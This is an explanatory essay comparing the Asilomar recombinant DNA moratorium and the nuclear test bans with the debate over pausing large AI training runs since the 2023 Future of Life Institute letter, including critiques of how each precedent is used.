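# The Asilomar and nuclear test ban precedents in the debate over pausing AI since 2023

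## The two precedents and what an argument from precedent claims

Since 2023, a pause on AI has meant a temporary halt to training systems more powerful than the best existing ones. The idea became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, published an open letter (the pause letter) calling for a halt of at least six months. When critics call a pause unrealistic, supporters often point to two precedents. In 1974 molecular biologists postponed certain gene-splicing experiments, and in February 1975 they agreed on safety rules at the Asilomar conference centre in California. From 1958 on, the nuclear powers stopped test explosions of their weapons, resumed them, and then restricted them in stages. Opponents reply that AI differs from both cases in ways that undermine the comparison. Both sides tend to give the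 history only a sentence or so, although much of the argument depends on its details.

### What a pause on training would stop

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which determine how the model turns an input into an output. A training run is the computation that sets those numbers. The developer starts from random values, feeds the model text, images or other data, measures how far its output is from the target, and adjusts the numbers slightly to reduce the error. A large run repeats this for weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. In later stages, developers usually adjust the numbers further by rewarding the model for good answers or completed tasks. Engineers measure the total computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Proposals that need a cutoff often use a compute threshold,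 a number of FLOP above which a developer must report a run, seek approval for it or not start it.

A training run produces a file that its owner can copy and run for millions of people, with each use costing a tiny fraction of what the training cost. A halt to large training runs therefore stops new models from runs above the size threshold but leaves every existing model in service. It also doesn't restrict smaller runs, academic research or chip manufacturing, unless the proposal names them as well.

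The two precedents are reasonably close in this respect, and neither measure took away anything that people already had. The biologists of 1974 put off making certain molecules, and the test bans forbid explosions that weapon designers use to learn whether a design works.

### Recombinant DNA, 1972 to 1976

Recombinant DNA is DNA made by joining pieces from different organisms. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, begins in 1972. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford had joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus, SV40, to DNA from *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. The natural next step was to put the combined DNA into *E. coli*, but Berg dropped the experiment after another scientist, Bob Pollack, raised concerns. A year later, Herbert Boyer told a conference of nucleic acid researchers about methods that made it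 far easier to combine DNA from any two organisms. The audience was excited but also worried enough to vote to send a letter to the US National Academy of Sciences, which set up a committee chaired by Berg.

*Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974), known as the Berg letter, was the committee's reply and appeared on 26 July 1974. It asked scientists throughout the world to join the committee's members in voluntarily deferring two types of experiment. The first was constructing new plasmids (small loops of DNA that bacteria copy and pass around) that might carry antibiotic resistance or toxin production into bacterial strains that lacked them. The second was linking DNA from animal viruses, including cancer-causing ones, to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. The committee asked only that colleagues carefully weigh plans for a further group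 of experiments, which joined ordinary animal DNA to bacterial DNA.

Later accounts are less exact about the moratorium's scope. Grace counts three delayed types of experiment, and the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* describes a request for a moratorium on recombinant DNA research in general. The narrower reading is correct, and it matters for any comparison with AI because the halt covered only part of a young field while other work continued.

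The letter set no end date. Its signatories asked scientists to defer the experiments until the hazards were better understood or there were adequate means of preventing the molecules' spread, and they asked for an international meeting early the next year. Both Grace and the National Library of Medicine report that scientists universally observed the moratorium.

The meeting took place at Asilomar on 24–27 February 1975. Around 150 scientists attended, along with lawyers, journalists and officials. They ended the general deferral after seven months and replaced it with a graded system of containment. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) said that containment should match the estimated risk of the experiment, and described four levels. At the lowest, researchers wore laboratory coats and did not eat, drink or smoke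 at the bench. At the highest, they worked behind air locks, under negative pressure, and showered on the way out. The organisers put even more weight on biological barriers, meaning bacteria and plasmids weakened so much that they could not survive or spread outside the laboratory.

The types of experiment named in 1974 then found places on this scale:

| Experiment | July 1974 | February 1975 |
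|---|---|---|
| Extending antibiotic resistance in human pathogens | Deferred | Allowed under moderate or high containment |
| Joining animal virus DNA to bacterial DNA | Deferred | Generally allowed under moderate containment, with weakened hosts |
| Joining DNA from warm-blooded animals to bacterial DNA | To be weighed carefully | Allowed under moderate containment, with weakened hosts |
| Cloning toxin genes | Deferred where it would give bacteria a new toxin | Still deferred |

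The organisers also withheld permission for cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms and for any culture of more than ten litres that could make a harmful product. Many of the weakened hosts did not exist yet. Berg and colleagues expected them "in the near future", so researchers who needed one still had to wait after permission was granted in February 1975. Grace records that James Watson and Stanley Cohen, who had both signed the Berg letter, voted against the organisers' document, as did Joshua Lederberg.

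For sixteen months after the conference, its recommendations served as provisional guidance. On 23 June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, issued its own guidelines. Singer (1976), one of the Asilomar organisers, described them as the product of a year and a half of intensive committee work. According to the official notice, *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*, they were stricter than the conference's proposals. They took effect the same day for the agency's own laboratories, grantees and contractors (NIH, 1976).

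The first version of the guidelines bound only research with NIH support, the Congressional Research Service (1982) explained, but an interagency committee later persuaded other federal agencies to require compliance from the scientists they funded. The guidelines never became law and were enforced through funding. The NIH relaxed them as evidence came in, and by 2015, Grace writes, they placed few constraints on the research.

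### Nuclear tests, 1958 to 2026

Imperiale and Casadevall (2025), in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*, contrast Asilomar, which individual scientists organised, with the Biological Weapons Convention, a treaty between states that took effect a month after the conference. Governments also produced the nuclear test bans, which took much longer.

India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, proposed a worldwide ban on nuclear tests in 1954. Four years later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain, then the only states with nuclear weapons, opened talks in Geneva and stopped testing while they talked. This moratorium began in November 1958 and consisted of parallel declarations, with no agreed text and no inspectors. At the end of 1959 President Eisenhower announced that the United States considered itself free to resume testing, though it would give notice first. France,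 which had made no promise, exploded its first bomb in February 1960. The three original powers still held back until the last days of August 1961, when the Soviet government announced that it would test again. It did so on 1 September, ending a halt of two years and ten months. The United States resumed testing underground by the middle of September, and at the end of October the Soviet Union set off the largest nuclear explosion in history.

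President Kennedy then sought a complete ban, but Washington and Moscow could not agree on the number of on-site inspections, according to *The CTBT, the Global Nuclear Test Moratorium* (2025), a history by the Arms Control Association's director, Daryl Kimball. After years of public protest over fallout, they settled for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which forbade tests in the air, in space and under water. Underground tests remained legal, and *30 years later* (2026), by IPPNW, a physicians' organisation that campaigns against nuclear weapons, notes that all the nuclear weapon states went on using them to develop new weapons. Kimball counts 2,056 tests from 1945 to 2017, of which 1,528 were underground, most of them after 1963.

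In July 1974, the month of the Berg letter, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which capped underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* describes the treaty as still in "Senate limbo" in the Reagan years, amid arguments over Soviet cheating. The treaty entered into force only in 1990.

The end of the Cold War changed the politics of nuclear testing. A protest movement in Kazakhstan pressed the Soviet government into closing its main test site and announcing a one-year moratorium in October 1991. The US Congress responded with its own moratorium, over the objections of President George H. W. Bush, and the last American test took place on 23 September 1992. Countries then negotiated a full ban. India blocked consensus in the disarmament conference, so supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly,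 which approved the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty on 10 September 1996 by 158 votes to 3.

Thirty years later, that treaty has not entered into force. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* counted 188 signatures and 179 ratifications in September 2026. But 44 named states must all ratify the treaty before it takes effect, and nine have not. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT)* lists the nine as China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. The US Senate voted the treaty down in 1999, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023.

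Testing has largely stopped all the same. Rusten (2026), in *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*, dates the last Chinese and French tests to 1996 and the last Indian and Pakistani ones to 1998; only North Korea has openly tested since, most recently in 2017. National moratoria sustain the halt, backed by states' legal duty not to undermine a treaty they have signed and by a monitoring network that already operates.

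That arrangement is under strain. In October 2025 President Trump announced that he had ordered nuclear testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. His energy secretary soon denied any plan for explosive tests, and none had taken place by September 2026. In February 2026 the US government accused China of a secret low-yield test in June 2020. China called this a lie, and the treaty's monitoring organisation replied that its data could not establish what had caused two very small seismic events on the day of the alleged test. The Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) reported that the accusations had still not been independently confirmed in October.

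"The test ban" can refer to an informal halt that collapsed, a treaty that moved explosions underground, a cap on their size, or a comprehensive treaty that is not in force but that nearly every state observes. Advocates who cite it as a success and opponents who cite it as a failure are usually referring to only one of these.

### The form of the argument

The argument from precedent is that restraint worked in an earlier case, either biology in 1974 or nuclear testing, and that because this case shared certain features with the development of AI, restraint can work for AI too.

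Saying that a precedent "worked" may mean that nearly everyone complied, that the restraint achieved its purpose, or that it left the world better off than it would otherwise have been. Grace separates these claims for Asilomar, asking whether the risks were real, whether the organisers met their intermediate goals, and what would have happened without them. Compliance with the 1974 moratorium was excellent, but it is much less clear whether the moratorium prevented any harm, given how far regulators later relaxed the rules. The three original parties to the Partial Test Ban Treaty likewise complied and stopped testing in the air, but they went on improving their warheads.

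The shared features need scrutiny too, since a similarity supports the argument only if it bears on why restraint succeeded. Grace started from the traits that make preparation for AI risk look unpromising, such as a novel danger, little concern among eminent scientists and a complicated prediction, and asked whether Asilomar had them as well. Any traits it shared would not rule out success. She found that the risk from recombinant DNA was about as hard to assess as the risk from AI but less novel, and that the scientists who raised it stood higher in their field than those then raising the alarm about AI did in theirs. The last finding is now dated, since Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in machine learning, signed the pause letter in 2023.

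A speaker can use a precedent in at least three ways: as an existence proof, a template or a warning. How closely the precedent must resemble the present case depends on which use the speaker intends.

An existence proof uses a single counterexample, however unusual, to refute a sweeping claim, such as that scientists never hold back from promising work or that rival powers never give up a military advantage. The opponent's best reply is to narrow the claim. For example, Asilomar does not refute the claim that nobody has ever halted a technology in which large companies had already invested heavily, because recombinant DNA had no practical application in February 1975, as Berg and colleagues observed. An existence proof also shows only that some sort of restraint is possible, not that it is likely.

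Using a precedent as a template is more demanding, because it means copying a design, such as graded safety levels in place of a ban, or a numerical limit on the size of a training run modeled on the 150-kiloton cap. The new case then has to resemble the old one in whatever made the design work. Containment levels work only if somebody can rank experiments by risk, and if walls, filters and weakened bacteria will hold what the experiments produce. A yield limit works only if outsiders can estimate the yield. If AI has no equivalent, the design fails, even though it worked well for biologists or diplomats.

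A speaker who uses a precedent as a warning points to a failure and its cause. The moratorium of 1958 to 1961 rested on declarations that any party could withdraw at will, and one party did. To serve as a warning about a voluntary AI pause, the moratorium needs to resemble it only in that weakness. Other differences may strengthen the warning. If three governments could not sustain an informal halt for three years, a larger and more varied group of AI developers might do worse. The warning loses its force if the proposed pause lacks the weakness, for example because it rests on a treaty with inspections.

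A difference between AI and a precedent may defeat one of these uses and leave the others untouched. If outsiders could not detect a training run the way seismologists detect an underground explosion, that would seriously weaken any plan to copy the test ban's monitoring network. It would still be true that hostile governments once agreed to give up a militarily useful activity, and the collapse of 1961 would look more relevant. The objection that AI is not like nuclear weapons is therefore incomplete until the speaker says which use of the comparison it rules out.

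### Hatz's review of the nuclear analogy

The fullest survey of how scholars use nuclear history in this field is *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Sophia Hatz, a peace and conflict researcher at Uppsala University. Hatz searched two academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, then searched their reference lists for more. She included works that were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain, which she defined broadly enough to include Cold War rivalry. She was left with 43 works after excluding those that barely engaged with a nuclear case, made no recommendations for AI, or only argued for extending existing treaties to particular AI applications.

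She sorted them into four problem areas. One group of works covers the early years of the atomic age, when physicists tried to keep fission research secret and governments debated international control. A second covers strategy between rival powers, including deterrence and technology races. A third covers possible models for international institutions and agreements. The newest group concerns domestic safety regulation and draws on nuclear power plant licensing, liability law and incident reporting.

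Hatz reports that critics of the analogy repeatedly cite the same differences. Nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the economy. Software is intangible and hard to detect. Private companies lead AI development, while states controlled nuclear weapons from early on. AI also advances quickly and unpredictably, and there is no agreement about its dangers comparable to the reaction to Hiroshima.

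Hatz accepts these differences but argues that they matter less than critics suppose, because much of the literature does not try to copy nuclear policy. Scholars borrow concepts, such as mutual deterrence, that help them state exactly how AI competition differs from the Cold War. They also draw cautionary lessons, often from the Baruch Plan, the 1946 US proposal to put dangerous nuclear activities under an international authority. On one reading, the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Scholars also use the boldness of early nuclear proposals to widen the range of ideas that people will take seriously now. Hatz concludes that these uses require some common ground between the two domains, but not the close similarity that copying a policy would require. A cautionary lesson can even be drawn from the differences between them.

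This fits the division into existence proof, template and warning fairly well, except that widening the imagination is weaker than an existence proof. The Baruch Plan failed, so it shows that great powers once seriously discussed radical control, but not that they ever accepted it.

Hatz's method also limits her conclusion. She selected works whose authors already thought the comparison worth making and had drawn recommendations from it, so it is unsurprising that they found it useful. She does not count how many of the 43 works use it in each way. A comparison can also serve a function despite its disanalogies and still yield false lessons. Hatz herself repeats the caution that there is only one historical case and no way to see what would have happened otherwise.

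Hardly any of this literature is about test bans, which is a further difficulty for the debate over a pause. The agreements and institutions Hatz discusses are mainly the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, the International Atomic Energy Agency, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty and the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty. She names no test-ban treaty, and her example search terms include "IAEA", "nonproliferation" and "atoms for peace" but nothing on testing.

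These instruments serve different purposes. The Non-Proliferation Treaty limits which states may have nuclear weapons. The atomic energy agency checks that civilian nuclear material is not used in bombs, and the missile treaties abolished or capped particular classes of arms. A commentary from the Stimson Center, a Washington research institute, calls agreements that cap arsenals quantitative and testing qualitative, since tests verify how well a weapon performs. A test ban leaves existing warheads in place but slows the development of better ones.

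The two kinds of agreement are politically linked. Kimball notes that during the negotiation of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, governments widely saw a test ban as part of what the nuclear powers owed in return. But evidence about one kind of agreement does not carry over to the other. The near-universal membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not prove that states will stop an activity they are all engaged in. Similarly, much of the criticism of an "IAEA for AI" is that inspectors would struggle to track software that anyone can copy, which does not establish whether they could detect a large training run in progress.

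## How the 2023 pause letter and its supporters used Asilomar

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, is dated 22 March, about a week after OpenAI released its model GPT-4. It mentions Asilomar once, near the start, when it quotes the Asilomar AI Principles, a list that came out of a meeting the institute held in 2017. The quoted principle says that advanced AI may bring "a profound change in the history of life on Earth" and deserves care and resources to match. The authors complained that nobody was planning on that scale, and they asked for a halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4. Nine days later, the institute's staff drew the comparison with the biologists' 1975 conference at Asilomar, on a separate page answering questions about the letter.

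### The 2017 principles and the letter's own precedents

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a three-day conference called Beneficial AI at the Asilomar grounds. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* (2023) describes the choice of venue as a deliberate reference to the geneticists. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge (CSER, 2017) described the event as a sequel to a 2015 conference in Puerto Rico. All three of the centre's co-founders gave talks or sat on panels, and two of them, Jaan Tallinn and Huw Price, signed the pause letter six years later. The institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) describes its conferences as "invite-only".

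The participants agreed on 23 principles covering research issues, ethics and values, and longer-term issues. The principles state aims, and none calls for stopping an experiment or classifies research by risk. The biologists' 1975 statement specified the kind of laboratory and weakened bacterium a given experiment needed. An AI company that wanted to follow the principle quoted in the pause letter would have to decide for itself how much care was enough. Quartz made much the same complaint, arguing that AI needed an industry-wide agreement on which research is hazardous and how to limit it.

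The pause letter argues from precedent only in its closing paragraph, which says, "Society has hit pause on other technologies with potentially catastrophic effects on society," and adds that it could do so again. A footnote gives four examples: human cloning, human germline modification (changes to DNA that children inherit), gain-of-function research (experiments that can make a pathogen more transmissible or more dangerous) and eugenics. The list does not include recombinant DNA or nuclear testing.

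Some of these examples are better evidence than others that a pause can work. Eugenics was a social programme that lost its legitimacy, and it wasn't temporarily suspended so that experts could write safety rules. The restrictions on cloning and germline modification are closer to open-ended bans than to a six-month halt. Gain-of-function research is the nearest match, because the US government stopped funding certain experiments in 2014 and resumed three years later under a new review process. *Trust in Science*, an article on gene editing, describes the same sequence in the germline debate and the Asilomar debate of the 1970s: informal talks among colleagues, a published call to ban certain uses, and then a larger conference to work out the details.

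### "Have we really done something like this before?"

The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause*, published on 31 March 2023, cites the 1975 conference as a precedent. Asked whether anyone had done something like this before, the staff wrote, "Look no further than the 1975 Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA." The page includes a disclaimer that the answers do not necessarily reflect the signatories' views, so the comparison is the institute's own.

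According to the answer, scientists had halted recombinant DNA experiments because of possible hazards, and the conference then allowed leading scientists and government experts to prohibit some experiments and design rules for doing the others safely. Biotechnology went on to make huge progress, and the institute took this as a sign that stepping back can build trust between scientists and society and speed things up later.

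The first step is broadly right, although the halt covered only the two types of experiment named in the Berg letter. The institute was wrong to place the hazards in "the 60's and 70's", because recombinant DNA did not exist in the 1960s. *Are there any good experiments that should not be done?* (Pollack and Cobb, 2022) dates the first alarm to June 1971, when Pollack was teaching a course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory and heard about the experiment planned in Berg's laboratory. Pollack and a colleague, Joseph Sambrook, drafted a letter to *Science* and *Nature* about the dangers but never sent it. Later that summer Berg lectured on the work at a summer school in Sicily. He recalls in *Asilomar Across the Atlantic* that some eighty people stayed up until about midnight arguing about the hazards and prospects of genetic engineering. The danger still looked remote, because joining DNA from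 arbitrary organisms was extremely difficult. Asimov's *The Biorisk Question* credits Janet Mertz's discovery about EcoRI, an enzyme that cuts DNA, with removing that barrier.

The correct dates change what the case is a precedent for. Three years passed between Pollack's alarm and the Berg letter, and the technique had been easy to use for only about half of those three years. The biologists therefore stopped when their field had barely begun, not after living with the hazards for perhaps a decade, as the institute's chronology implies. By March 2023 the public was already using large AI models on a huge scale, so a supporter of the pause has to explain why a halt could still work at that later stage.

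The answer should also have cited the Berg letter of July 1974 instead of the Asilomar conference, because the questioner wanted an example of a pause and the letter began it. The Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will* places the pause a few months before the conference, and Quartz describes the conference's purpose as deciding whether, and on what conditions, to lift it. The conference is therefore a precedent for resuming work under rules, which was the second half of the 2023 pause letter's plan.

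In the second step, the institute got the content of the rules roughly right but overstated the authority of the people who made them. Cobb (2025), in *Money and murder*, counts about 150 people at the conference, most of them American scientists, with representatives of companies and government agencies and 16 journalists. The participants could not prohibit anything. They recommended that colleagues continue to hold off from the most dangerous experiments, but the recommendations became binding only when the NIH attached rules to its grants sixteen months later.

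The pause letter also set a much higher bar for restarting than the biologists had. *Biosafety and Biosecurity in Containment* credits the Asilomar conference with two basic principles, one of which was to match containment to the estimated risk. This allowed experiments to go ahead under uncertainty, without proof that they were safe. The pause letter called for protocols that would make AI systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". In support, it cited the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, but these require only that systems "do not pose unreasonable safety risk", a weaker test that is closer to the one the biologists used. Had the biologists insisted on safety beyond a reasonable doubt, much of their research would probably have stayed on hold after February 1975, because they knew so little about the hazards.

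On the third step, progress did follow the pause. Quartz dates the first products of the new industry to the mid-1980s and cites Berg's statement that the research had caused no major reported incidents. It is much harder to show that the pause contributed, since biotechnology might have grown just as fast without it. The record shows at most that a short, narrow halt did not prevent rapid progress afterwards, which is still evidence against the claim that a pause must cripple a field.

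The claim about trust has less support, at least for the first few years. James Watson, who had signed the Berg letter, came to regard the moratorium as "a silly emotional response", according to Distillations, the magazine of the Science History Institute. In 1977, while Congress was debating legislation, Berg wrote to a senator that the whole exercise had become "nightmarish and disastrous" for many scientists. Looking back in 2008, however, he thought the guidelines had worked very well and that the journalists' presence at the conference had encouraged responsible public discussion.

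These judgments are compatible if the 1974 letter alarmed the public and three decades without an accident reassured it. In that case, the trust came mainly from the safety record, and a developer that paused AI training could expect some years of suspicion before it gained the public's trust. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) calls the story that scientists governed themselves and so secured public trust "near-mythic", and critics charge that the Asilomar meeting excluded the public.

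### What the letter copied from 1974

The pause letter did not mention the Berg letter, but it followed the same plan closely. In both cases, people who knew the technology publicly asked their colleagues to halt part of the field for a short time while experts wrote rules. The 2023 letter stressed that it did not mean "a pause on AI development in general", and the staff added in their answers that systems already on the market could stay there.

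The proposed six-month pause was also close to the Asilomar timetable, perhaps by accident. The biologists took seven months to get from their letter to provisional rules and nearly two years to reach official ones, in a small field where the leading figures knew one another. Six months would therefore have been about long enough to outline the AI protocols. The Future of Life Institute seems to have understood this, since its staff conceded that the measures they wanted would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months" and hoped the pause would help build political will for them. But the letter leaves unclear what should happen if the six months ran out before the protocols were ready. Berg's committee had avoided that problem by tying the end of the deferral to better knowledge or better containment.

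The pause letter resembles the Berg letter less closely in who signed it. Eleven scientists signed the Berg letter, all of them close to the research. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* records that they included Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen, whose method had made gene splicing practical. The eleven asked others to join them in putting off experiments that they could have done themselves. The pause letter had 27,565 signatures by 5 May 2023. Its prominent signatories included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, as well as the historian Yuval Noah Harari, the former presidential candidate Andrew Yang and Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak. Emad Mostaque, who ran the AI developer Stability AI, also signed, but the institute's list of prominent names does not include the heads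 of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic, the companies that would have had to stop.

Most signatories were thus asking others to make the sacrifice. The institute's staff wrote the text after consulting Bengio, Russell and the heads of several AI non-profits, and the other signatories first saw it when the institute asked them to sign. To try to hold the labs to their own words, the letter quoted an OpenAI statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training future systems, and to limit the growth of computation, and responded, "That point is now."

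Unlike the Berg letter, the 2023 pause letter also called on governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not quickly agree to pause. The biologists had seen government action as a threat, and had gone to Asilomar partly to keep legislators out.

### The missing list of experiments

Berg's committee named the experiments it wanted to stop and gave a reason for each. Putting antibiotic resistance genes into bacteria that lacked them could make infections harder to treat. Putting DNA from animal viruses into bacteria that live in people might spread cancer. The committee urged caution with other animal DNA because much of it shares sequences with tumour viruses. A biologist could check a planned experiment against the committee's letter and know whether to go ahead.

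The pause letter gives "more powerful than GPT-4" as its only criterion and does not define power. On their question page, the institute's staff raised the objection that nobody knows what the phrase means. They replied that most researchers regarded the total computation in a training run as a good proxy, so a pause "could, for example" apply above some threshold, but they gave no number. Elsewhere on the page they described the target as models "larger than GPT-4", which is a different measure because a smaller model trained on more data can use more computation in total.

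Even with an agreed measure, a rival lab that wanted to comply could not have worked out how much computation it was allowed to use, because OpenAI had not published the details of GPT-4's training. Quartz reports that the company cited both competition and safety as reasons. A compute threshold in the letter, stated in FLOP, would have solved this problem.

"Pause Giant AI Experiments" did not name particular experiments because it warned of "emergent capabilities", abilities that nobody had predicted and that would appear as models grew larger. On that view the danger comes from scale itself, and no list of forbidden experiments could capture it, whereas the biologists had feared particular combinations of DNA. The halt therefore could not end as the one in 1975 did. At Asilomar the participants considered the deferred experiments one by one, allowed most of them to resume under suitable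 containment and held a few back. Before developers and regulators could do the same with "more powerful" systems, they would have had to divide that category by size or by tested abilities, which was part of the work the six months were meant for.

### Rogers and other commentary in 2023

Michael Rogers, who covered the original Asilomar conference as a journalist, compared the two letters in the *Los Angeles Times* on 25 June 2023. In *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI*, Rogers (2023) remembers four days of contentious sessions at which careers, work in progress and the freedom of research all seemed to be at stake. The scientists feared that if they did not regulate themselves, Congress would do so more strictly. They approved their guidelines on the last day, with only hours to spare.

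Rogers was struck most by the similarity in the public reaction. In both cases people attached much wider political, social and even spiritual worries to a fairly specific warning. The biologists had written about accidentally creating new diseases, but opponents of genetic engineering were soon talking about viruses designed to kill one racial group and enhancements for the children of the rich. People protested in the streets in San Francisco and in Cambridge, Massachusetts, whose mayor warned of "monsters". After the pause letter, people likewise imagined total surveillance, a nuclear war started by a military AI, and mass unemployment. The parallel is inexact, because the pause letter itself had raised several of these wider worries. It asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda, take over all the jobs or eventually replace humanity. Rogers also says the letter warned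 of an "AI extinction event", but that phrase does not appear in it.

Rogers thought AI was the harder problem because private companies did much of the research, and universities had been easier to regulate. Existing laws on cybercrime, privacy and discrimination already covered many of the fears, so it was unclear how many new laws were needed. Politicians would also probably write the rules this time, since the European Parliament had just passed its draft AI Act. Quartz also pointed to the difference in institutions, citing Berg's observation that most recombinant DNA researchers of the 1970s worked in public ones and could speak freely together. The article nevertheless ends by recommending Asilomar as a model, and it likens Berg's committee to Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist who left Google in May 2023 to talk openly about AI's risks. Both gave warnings, but Hinton's departure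 did not stop any experiment.

Rogers argued that genetics had proved far more complicated than anyone expected in 1975 and that AI might too, which would leave "plenty of time" to decide what to do about the extreme risks. The argument depends on a claim that an AI could endanger humanity only if it were conscious. Many people who worry about AI reject that claim. They fear that a capable system could do harm by pursuing the wrong goals, even if it were not conscious. Slow progress in one science also does not predict slow progress in another.

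### What became of the request

The six months passed without a pause. No leading developer announced that it would stop in response to the letter, and no government imposed a moratorium. Compliance with the 1974 moratorium, by contrast, was universal. The institute had anticipated one reason for the difference. It suggested that the labs might privately welcome a pause but felt competitive pressure to continue, and that a public promise by all of them would relieve that pressure. But the letter included no way to get the first lab to promise, and because it called for a pause that included every key actor, each company could wait for the others.

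The Future of Life Institute reported that more than 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors had signed the letter by the end of March. In the letter's first week, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the US Federal Trade Commission to block new GPT releases, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, used the occasion to press governments to adopt its ethical framework for AI. The institute presented both as signs of momentum, but the advocacy group's president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the letter, so the group's complaint was hardly an independent response.

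Three years later, the companies themselves began to talk about slowing down. On 14 September, Ruwitch and Martínez (2026), in *AI industry leaders call for development to slow down*, linked the change to a string of security incidents involving AI agents and to a high-profile resignation. The same day, Detrow and Kurtzleben (2026), in *A roundtable on the rapid acceleration of AI*, described the wish to slow down as the industry's "new message". Public radio returned to the biologists' example on 23 October with KASU's *What the AI race can learn from a historic pause* (2026), a *Here & Now* segment that started from the fact that some leaders of the AI race now wanted a slowdown for safety.

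This made the comparison with 1974 closer in one respect, because the people calling for restraint now included some who could exercise it. The comparison was still incomplete because Berg and the other signatories had announced that they were deferring specific experiments, while a company that says it would like the field to slow down has not yet given up any of its own work.

The companies also faced a suspicion that the biologists had not faced in the same form. *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reported in September that critics feared a slowdown could entrench the largest laboratories just as others were trying to catch up. In 2023 the institute had addressed the opposite worry, saying that six months was too short for anyone to catch up with the leaders. Which worry is justified depends on whom the rule covers. A halt that binds only the leading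 companies lets their rivals gain on them, while a cap on every training run above a certain size preserves the leaders' advantage until the cap is lifted.

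## The criticism that Asilomar let scientists set the terms

The suspicion that an AI slowdown would mainly serve the companies proposing it resembles an older complaint about Asilomar. Some scholars of science and politics accept that AI resembles recombinant DNA but reject the precedent because they think the 1975 conference was a bad way to make decisions about a technology. Most people who reject the precedent instead say that AI differs too much from recombinant DNA. In *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, Clark (2025) reports that Luis Campos, a historian at Rice University, distinguishes three competing memories of the conference. Some people remember it as a model of ethical self-government, others, like James Watson, as a needless disruption of good science, and a third group as an elitist and self-serving attempt to escape regulation.

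### From the guest list to the power to decide

Critics start with who attended. Americans dominated the meeting, a few Europeans came, and nobody represented the developing world, according to *CRISPR Democracy*, a 2015 essay in Issues in Science and Technology that Hurlbut wrote with Sheila Jasanoff and Krishanu Saha. Alexander Capron, a lawyer who attended, recalls in Genetic Literacy Project's *The Asilomar conference and its lessons for the regulation of gene-editing* (2015) that he was one of four non-scientists, a count that must leave out the journalists. His job was to explain how severely society would punish the scientists if a dangerous organism escaped. Capron told Michigan Public's *50 years after a seminal conference, big questions about biotechnology remain* (2025) that the lawyers also warned the researchers that if they were careless, "there would be others who would step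 in", and that these outsiders would know less and care less about the scientists' enthusiasm.

These participants then defined the problem as the one they feared, accidental escape from the laboratory, and containment was a sensible answer to it. *CRISPR Democracy* argues that narrowing the question to the risks scientists knew best obliged everyone else to defer to them. The organisers explicitly kept biosecurity (protection against deliberate misuse) and ethics off the agenda. Participants did not consider the deliberate release of engineered organisms, because they felt unable to assess it reliably. The essay also says that the difference between laboratory and industrial scale never came up, but this is overstated, since the conference statement did restrict large cultures.

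Two of the omissions look worse in hindsight. Cobb writes in the Los Angeles Review of Books that the Soviet Union had just begun a secret biological weapons programme, and that members of its delegation at Asilomar were involved in it. The recent Biological Weapons Convention had seemed to settle the question of weapons. Most participants also didn't know how close the research was to commercial use. A few weeks before the meeting, Berg was horrified to learn that Stanford and the University of California, San Francisco had quietly sought a patent on a key gene-splicing technique. The inventors, Cohen and Boyer, had both signed the Berg letter. Cobb thinks that if the patent had become known in time, the scientists' self-regulation would have looked like a way of getting rich.

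In 1974 David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told an MIT audience that the coming Asilomar meeting was a way of "avoiding governmental responses", according to GMWatch, a site that campaigns against genetically modified crops. The historian Susan Wright, quoted by the campaign group Biosafety Now, argues that the conference was designed to support an earlier decision that the NIH would develop voluntary controls, and that the organisers therefore had to exclude military, industrial and medical uses. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy and "making it in private".

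Baltimore's remark is good evidence that the organisers wanted to prevent government regulation. It is weaker evidence that they left subjects out for that purpose, because they had more innocent reasons for at least two of the omissions. A treaty already covered weapons, and nobody knew how to assess environmental release. But the critics' case does not depend on bad motives, because a group that sincerely considers only the questions it can answer still decides for everyone else which questions are considered.

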